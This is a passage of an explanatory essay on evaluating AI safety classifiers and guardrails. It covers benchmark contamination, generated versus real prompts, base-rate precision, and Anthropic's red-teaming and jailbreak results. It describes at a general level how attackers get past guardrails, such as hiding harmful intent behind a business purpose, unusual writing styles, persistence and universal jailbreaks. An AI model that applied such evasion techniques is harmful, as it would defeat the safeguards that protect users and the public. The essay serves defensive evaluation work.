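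These were all reasoning and coding benchmarks, and the numbers don't carry over to safety classifiers. Semantic duplicates are harder to define for a classifier. Two versions of a maths problem share a solution, but a classifier only has to output "harmful" or "harmless". Any harmful training prompt may therefore help it a little with any harmful test prompt. Still, a classifier trained on rewordings of half a safety benchmark could plausibly learn the topics, phrasing and labelling habits of the whole benchmark. Fomin's probes were often much more accurate on a dataset when their training data included the rest of that dataset.

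### When a score falls on new prompts

A company that downloads a guardrail usually can't search the guardrail's training data. It can compare the guardrail's scores on public prompts and new ones, but a much lower score on the new prompts doesn't prove contamination.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop, but acknowledges that the new prompts could come from a different distribution.

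One alternative explanation is that the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The rows of Young's table of sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the table gives the total as 510, and only 510 fits the paper's other results. On that count, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A guardrail that flags almost nothing would be much less accurate on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

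Young also reports each guardrail's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, so we can estimate how many it caught in each set. The figures below are ranges because the paper doesn't give separate results for the 10 new harmless prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
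| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Class mix explains about 24 of the 26 points that LlamaGuard-3-8B lost, since the model caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Class mix explains at most about 1 of the 57 points that Qwen3Guard lost.

The calculation also weakens Young's suggestion that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least. LlamaGuard-3-8B held up about as well on harmful prompts. Its overall accuracy fell further because most of the harmless prompts disappeared, and it had been right on 97.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 65.7% for Granite.

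Qwen3Guard's fall is probably due in large part to Young writing many of the new prompts to hide harmful intent behind a plausible business or research purpose. JailbreakBench prompts ask directly for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. Across all the guardrails, 96.8% of verdicts on the business prompts were wrong. When nearly every guardrail fails on a category, difficult prompts are a more likely cause than one guardrail's training data.

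Some public prompts were also hard. More than half of the verdicts were wrong on two public collections of jailbreaks, one of them from 2022 and 2023.

Some of the labels are also disputable. One new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access. Young presents it as an attack, but many people ask this question for legitimate reasons, and a guardrail arguably should allow it. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but they could all have applied the same questionable rule.

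Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if a fifth of the 135 harmful labels were wrong and Qwen3Guard had let all of those prompts through, it would still have caught at most about 45% of the rest.

The results are therefore compatible with contamination, but harder prompts alone could produce the same fall. Disguised requests are a problem in either case, so a company choosing a guardrail should take the result seriously.

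The comparison in *GuardNet* has a similar weakness, because its two test sets measure different things. The 50 generated prompts test for injections and jailbreaks, while the 200 prompts from JailbreakBench are plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on the first set and 0.000 on the second, which Neves and colleagues interpret as evidence of memorisation. But protectai-v2 is a prompt injection detector, and a request for malware isn't an injection if it doesn't try to override any instructions. The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which is roughly what it should do if it looks only for injections.

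The score of 0.000 also exaggerates the failure. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 across a range of thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag everything would have given 0.667, because half the prompts are harmful. Their own system scored 0.714, only slightly higher. The AUROC of protectai-v2 was 0.600, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones a little more often than chance.

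### Designs that could separate the causes

One way to separate contamination from difficulty is to pair each public prompt with a rewrite that makes the same request in new words, keeping length and directness about the same so that difficulty changes little. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the types of rewrite before scoring, then reporting the scores on both versions with their margins of error. If the score is clearly lower on the rewrites, the classifier may have relied on the original wording.

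Separating framing from contamination in Young's comparison would require adding a business purpose to the public requests and removing it from the new ones, which would give four groups of prompts. If the framing is the problem, Qwen3Guard should do badly on both framed groups and well on both direct groups. If contamination is the problem, it should do better on the direct public prompts than on the direct new ones.

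Rewriting test problems is a good way to expose verbatim memorisation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers changed the wording or the numbers in the problems, scores fell back to the near-zero level of models that had never trained on the test set.

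But testing on rewrites can miss contamination by semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues' models did better on the original MuSR items after training on differently worded versions, so they would probably do better on a new rewording too. A classifier that does equally well on originals and rewrites probably hasn't just memorised the wording, but its training data could still contain semantic duplicates. The two studies' results may differ because Schaeffer and colleagues used much smaller models (at most 344 million parameters) and added exact copies during pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

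Another option is to control for difficulty with a second classifier that can't have trained on the public prompts, for example because it is older than the benchmark. If P and N are the shares of harmful prompts that a classifier catches in the public and new sets, then

excess fall = (P − N for the suspect classifier) − (P − N for the control)

Suppose the suspect classifier falls from 90% to 35% and the control from 80% to 30%. The control's fall suggests that difficulty accounts for about 50 of the suspect classifier's 55 points, leaving 5 for contamination or some other difference between the two classifiers. The control has to be reasonably good on the public prompts, because a classifier that catches only 21% of them has little room to fall. Spiesberger and colleagues had this problem with a control benchmark for MuSR, on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance even before fine-tuning.

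The most direct evidence comes from training models with and without the test items while keeping everything else the same. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of copies of the test items. This takes a lot of compute for large models but little for a small classifier. The scam company could train its classifier once with rewordings of half a public benchmark and once with the same number of other prompts. Comparing the two versions' scores on the other half would show whether the gain on held-out items also occurs in its own classifier.

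A developer can also contaminate the training data deliberately. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding a random selection of test items to the training data at known rates. Because the developer knows which items were added, they can use them to calibrate a predictor that estimates how likely the model is to have memorised any other item. Simple predictors use signals such as the probability the model assigns to the item's text.

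Let y be 1 if the model got an item right and 0 if not, p the estimated chance that the item was in training, and q the estimated chance that the model would have got it right without contamination. The corrected score is

average of [ p × q + (1 − p) × y ]

For example, suppose a test has 400 items and the model has memorised 100 of them. It gets all 100 right, along with 240 of the other 300, so its score is 85%. Dropping the memorised items gives 240 of 300, or 80%. But if the memorised items were unusually hard and the model would have got only 60 of them right without contamination, its true score is 300 of 400, or 75%, which is what the formula gives with accurate estimates of p and q.

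Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of LLMs in which only one model had trained on items from five public benchmarks. Ten examples were enough to calibrate a simple memorisation predictor, but estimating q took far more data. The predictors were nearly perfect for items that had appeared 64 or more times in training, but barely better than guessing (AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56) for items that had appeared once.

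The method needs access to the training process, so a company can't use it on a guardrail it has downloaded. It also treats gains on other test items as genuine generalisation. If training on rewordings of some prompts raises a classifier's score on the rest of the benchmark, as happened with MuSR, the corrected score will still include that gain.

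## What generated tests say about real users

On its generated test, the scam company's classifier caught 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The company might take these figures as evidence for any of three claims:

| Claim | What has to be true | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier handles prompts from this generator | The training data contains no relatives of the test prompts, the labels are right, and the test has enough seeds | Leakage or a shared labeller can raise the score unnoticed |
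| It handles ordinary traffic | The test also covers the requests people send, in known proportions, and real requests are about as hard to classify as generated ones | People write differently from generators, and the staff's seeds leave some requests out |
| It withstands adaptive users | Nobody who keeps changing a harmful request can get it past the classifier | The test is a fixed list of prompts, and users can write others |

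To get from generated prompts to ordinary traffic, suppose that real scam requests fall into kinds, such as fake bank texts and romance scams. If s_k is the share of real scam requests that are of kind k, and m_k is the share of those that the classifier misses, then

miss rate in traffic = Σ s_k × m_k

The generated test contains each kind of request in the proportion the staff chose for the seeds. If the company knew the real proportions, it could correct for the difference by weighting the results. Weighting wouldn't correct for real requests being harder than generated ones of the same kind, or for kinds that no seed covers.

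If the test covers 80% of real scam requests and the 10% miss rate holds for those, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the remaining requests the classifier misses. The upper end is probably too high, because classifiers often catch kinds of harm that their training data lacks. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier did so in three of the four categories they withheld.

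### Precision when harm is rare

McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets, so half of the texts were high-stakes. In real traffic, harmful prompts are much rarer. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = π × t / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

For a classifier that matches their best probe, with a true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, this gives:

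| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 82.7% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 30.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 23 |

If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a million prompts would include 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier would catch 430 of them, miss 570 and flag 9,990 harmless prompts. If it were used as a first filter, a slower classifier would have to check only the 10,420 flagged prompts instead of all million.

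For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.043%. A small test can't establish a rate that low. If a classifier makes no errors on n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. The company would therefore need about 7,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. Its test has 200, and a perfect result on those would still be compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

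The false positive rate on a generated test may also be higher than the rate for real users. The company's harmless seeds include reminders about unpaid invoices, which resemble scams, while most people use a writing assistant for things that look nothing like a scam. A classifier that flags 5% of the generated harmless prompts might flag a far smaller share of real ones.

Real conversations give a better estimate of the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so the WildChat estimate was too high, but by less than a factor of three.

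F1 also changes with the share of harmful prompts. The scam classifier has an F1 of 0.92 on its balanced test. If only 7% of the prompts were harmful, the same true and false positive rates would give an F1 of 0.70. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three test sets, one with about 7% toxic prompts and another with 44% unsafe ones, so a guardrail's three scores aren't directly comparable. It also reports the share of unsafe prompts each guardrail catches and the share of safe ones it allows, which don't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts.

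### How real prompts differ

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of these, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts. The share of harmful prompts depends on the product and the definition of harm, since Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of OpenAI's prompts.

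Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on several datasets and tested each version on half of ToxicChat:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 0.284 |
| ToxiGen (written by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 0.305 |
| ConvAbuse (people talking to earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 0.516 |
| The other half of ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.721 |

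The classifier trained on ToxiGen raised about four false alarms for every correct flag. However, training on human-written comments gave an even lower F1, so generated text alone doesn't explain the poor result. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups and Jigsaw of comments, while ToxicChat consists mostly of questions and instructions. Of the three outside datasets, ConvAbuse was closest to ToxicChat in setting, and training on it gave the best result. Part of the lead in the last row is the usual advantage of testing on data from the same source as the training data.

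Prompts written for safety tests can also be too blunt. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counts the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and reports an unusual number of openly incriminating expressions, such as "commit identity theft". It argues that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely write this way. The counts are good evidence about the two datasets but don't show what bad actors write. If the argument is right, a classifier could do well on these sets by recognising a few alarming phrases.

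### Simulated users and real ones

More recent studies compare real users with LLMs that simulate them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 such simulators. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator the real user's goal from each conversation. An LLM then described how each real or simulated user behaved, for example how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

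They report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On each task, even the closest simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. UserLM-8b's result on writing may be inflated because the model was trained on WildChat.

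Most of the simulators behaved similarly to one another, so a second generator may add less variety than the scam company hopes, although combining simulators with complementary behaviour did reduce the gap. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator seemed close to real users because the texts shared topics and vocabulary. A company that compares only the embeddings of real and generated prompts could be falsely reassured for the same reason.

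The gap may be smaller for a classifier that reads single prompts. The simulators were better at imitating what users ask for and the background they provide than at imitating their style and the way a conversation develops.

Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages, compared with 19.9% of real users'. Messages had similar word counts, so checking length would not have revealed the difference. Telling the simulators to be less polite was a partial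 fix.

Simulators differ in their faults. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how users respond when a chatbot challenges or endorses their opinion. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, but the rates for another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude differed between the cases much as people's did. Developers therefore have to check the particular model they use. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found similarities and significant differences in a controlled comparison of humans and agents.

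None of these simulators played a scammer. The results make it plausible that generated scam requests are more polite and more explicit than real ones, but they don't show how much that difference would affect a safety classifier.

### Choosing between classifiers

A generated test might give the wrong error rates but still rank classifiers correctly. This would happen if real prompts were harder than generated ones by about the same amount for every classifier. The ranking could differ on real prompts if one classifier benefits more than another from patterns in the generated prompts, for example because it was trained on prompts from the same generator.

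Research on search engines suggests how this can happen. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* examines systems from a 2024 search competition and Umbrela, an LLM evaluator that rates how relevant each result is. The researchers used Umbrela to reorder the systems' results, then had both Umbrela and people score the new order. The two sets of scores differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's ratings, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ratings.

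People did judge the reordered results to be better, so Umbrela was useful for improving systems. But once systems had used it to reorder their results, it was a poor way to evaluate them. Similarly, a generator can produce good training data for a classifier but poor prompts for testing that same classifier. The analogy isn't exact, because Umbrela scored results while a generator writes prompts.

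A correct ranking of systems doesn't show that the individual labels are right. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* cites a study of conversational systems in which two methods could rank the systems identically while their agreement on individual judgements was as low as 0.12.

An LLM's bias toward its own model family can also distort a ranking, mainly through the labels. If the company's generator also labels the test, and one of the candidates is a prompted classifier built on the same model, that candidate's score is inflated because it tends to agree with its own model's labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests keeping one model family for evaluation only, or taking a majority vote among several models and leaving out any related to the system under test. The second option is safer if models share training data.

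There is little direct evidence on how well generated prompts rank safety classifiers. Studies of other kinds of tests suggest that rankings can change a lot from one test to another. Liu found that rankings on two prompt injection benchmarks were essentially unrelated. In Young's study, Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful prompts than Granite Guardian on public benchmarks but fewer on new prompts.

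The company could check its rankings by asking contractors to write requests for the same situations that the generator received. Suppose it tests five classifiers on both sets of requests, and the two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of classifiers. Two random rankings would agree on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time, so the company would need more classifiers, or larger differences between them, to draw a firm conclusion.

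### Why an average doesn't bound the worst case

Suppose the company's improved classifier misses none of 400 independent harmful test prompts. By the formula for zero errors, its miss rate is then below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. If the prompts came from only 40 seeds, the effective sample would be the 73 calculated earlier, and the limit would be about 4%.

Either limit applies only to prompts drawn at random from that generator. The test estimates

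average miss rate = (1/n) Σ miss(xᵢ)

where miss(xᵢ) is 1 if the classifier passes harmful prompt xᵢ and 0 if it catches it. An adaptive user needs only one prompt x for which miss(x) is 1, and it doesn't matter how rarely the generator would write it.

Suppose the classifier lets through every scam request written in an unusual style, which the generator produces once in 100,000 prompts. A test with 400 prompts has about a 0.4% chance of including one in that style. A user who comes across the style can get scam requests through every time and tell others about it.

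Persistence alone also helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.75% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 53% chance of getting through at least once. People who learn from each refusal should do better. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically find new ways around defences that used to work.

An imperfect classifier can still reduce harm, since many people give up and repeated refusals can draw attention to an account. Its effect also depends on how much help the user needs. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model of a complex scientific process in which an attacker needs detailed answers at every step. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of getting through, someone who needs ten has only a 0.6% chance of getting them all, whereas a scammer may need just one message. The model doesn't hold if a single jailbreak works for every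 step, which is why Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work for most harmful questions in a field.

### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

Red-teaming means trying to break a system on purpose. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team a prototype that protected Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours in total.

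The attackers had to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model provides. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and no attacker got them for more than six questions across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals reported earlier comes from a later classifier that covered only chemical weapons and that the attackers never targeted. Together, the two results therefore don't show that a system with few refusals survived thousands of hours of attack. The 0.38-point increase also represents only 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, so its margin of error is nearly 0.2 points.

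Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved training method to the original set of weapons topics. This version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic and let through fewer of the attacks recorded during the programme than the prototype had. But the people who wrote those attacks had adapted to the prototype, and might have found other weaknesses in the new version if they had been able to attack it.

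Red-teaming can also reveal faults outside the classifier. In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak was due to a deployment error that let some text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone, with generated or real prompts, would have missed this error.

Anthropic continued testing after the first programme. It opened a public demo to attackers from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, turned up one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. This was presumably after the 3,000 hours described in the paper.

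Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
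| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to rank it with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes equally skilled attackers making independent attempts. The questions and payments also changed during the comparison.

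The bounty programme for the third system in the table found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teaming is better evidence about adaptive users than a fixed test is, but failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists.

The production figures come from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic without blocking anything. The final system ran this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

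A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for some users. If chemists sent 1% of queries and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of their queries.

### What happened after a launch

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, illustrates both kinds of error. Before the launch, according to Anthropic, government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 12 June the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the cybersecurity safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities.

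Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms in biology at first. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model in its tests.

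*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the launch safeguards also lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a capability test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Most users never ask such questions, so a random sample of traffic would have shown little sign of the problem.

### What generated tests are good for

A failure on a generated test is often more informative than a pass. If the classifier misses a generated request for a fake text message from a bank, the company has found a real weakness, provided the label is right and a person could plausibly send the request. The company doesn't need to know how common such requests are before fixing it.

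Generated tests can also cover harms that are rare in traffic, because the company can choose how many prompts to generate for each type of scam. Broad coverage is valuable because guardrails have different weak spots. *Poly-Guard* (2025) describes a test of 19 guardrails that used material based on safety policies from eight domains. The guardrails tended to do well in some domains and badly in others, which a single average would have hidden.

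A fixed generated test is particularly useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a classifier fails on prompts that the old one handled. Suppose that, on a test of 400 harmful prompts, the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed. The miss rate rises by only 2.25 percentage points, less than the usual margin of error for one version's score. But if the two versions were equally good, the 15 prompts on which they differ would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 only about 3.5% of the time. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt can therefore reveal a change that comparing their overall scores could miss. This calculation assumes that the prompts are unrelated. If several of the 15 share a seed, the company should count seed families instead.

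The company can also generate a new test whenever the old one has leaked or the staff have tuned the classifier to it too often. It should run the current classifier on both tests before retiring the old one. Otherwise, a change in score might only mean the new prompts are easier or harder.

### Evidence from outside the generator

The company can get evidence about adaptive users by paying people to attack the classifier. These attackers can respond to refusals and may think of scams that the staff didn't. Their results still depend on their skills, time and incentives. Sharma and colleagues paid attackers once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, which they note gave attackers less reason to look for stronger attacks. The choice of questions also affects the results. They received only four successful reports for their hardest question and more than 30 for their easiest.

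Incident reports come from actual use and may reveal weaknesses that no tester looked for. But a scammer who gets a convincing message has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. Researchers therefore can't calculate a miss rate from the number of reports. Reports also vary in seriousness, and Anthropic notes there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

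Samples of real traffic are best for measuring false alarms. A shadow deployment can count flags without anyone reading users' prompts, and the company can remove personal details before people label a sample of the flagged prompts. In the example with one harmful prompt in 1,000 and 4.1% precision, labelling 500 randomly chosen flags would estimate the precision to within about 2 percentage points.

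Harmful prompts that the classifier misses are much harder to find this way. In that example, the classifier passes 989,580 of a million prompts, and only 570 of those are harmful. A random sample of 5,000 passed prompts would contain about three harmful ones. The company could label more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold, but it would still miss harmful prompts with very low scores. Some harmful prompts can't be recognised from the text at all, such as a fraudulent landlord's request for a friendly message about a deposit.

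Each confirmed miss can become a seed for new tests. If someone reports a scam request that got through, the generator can write variations on it. The company can keep these out of training and use them to check whether a fix works on more than the original wording.
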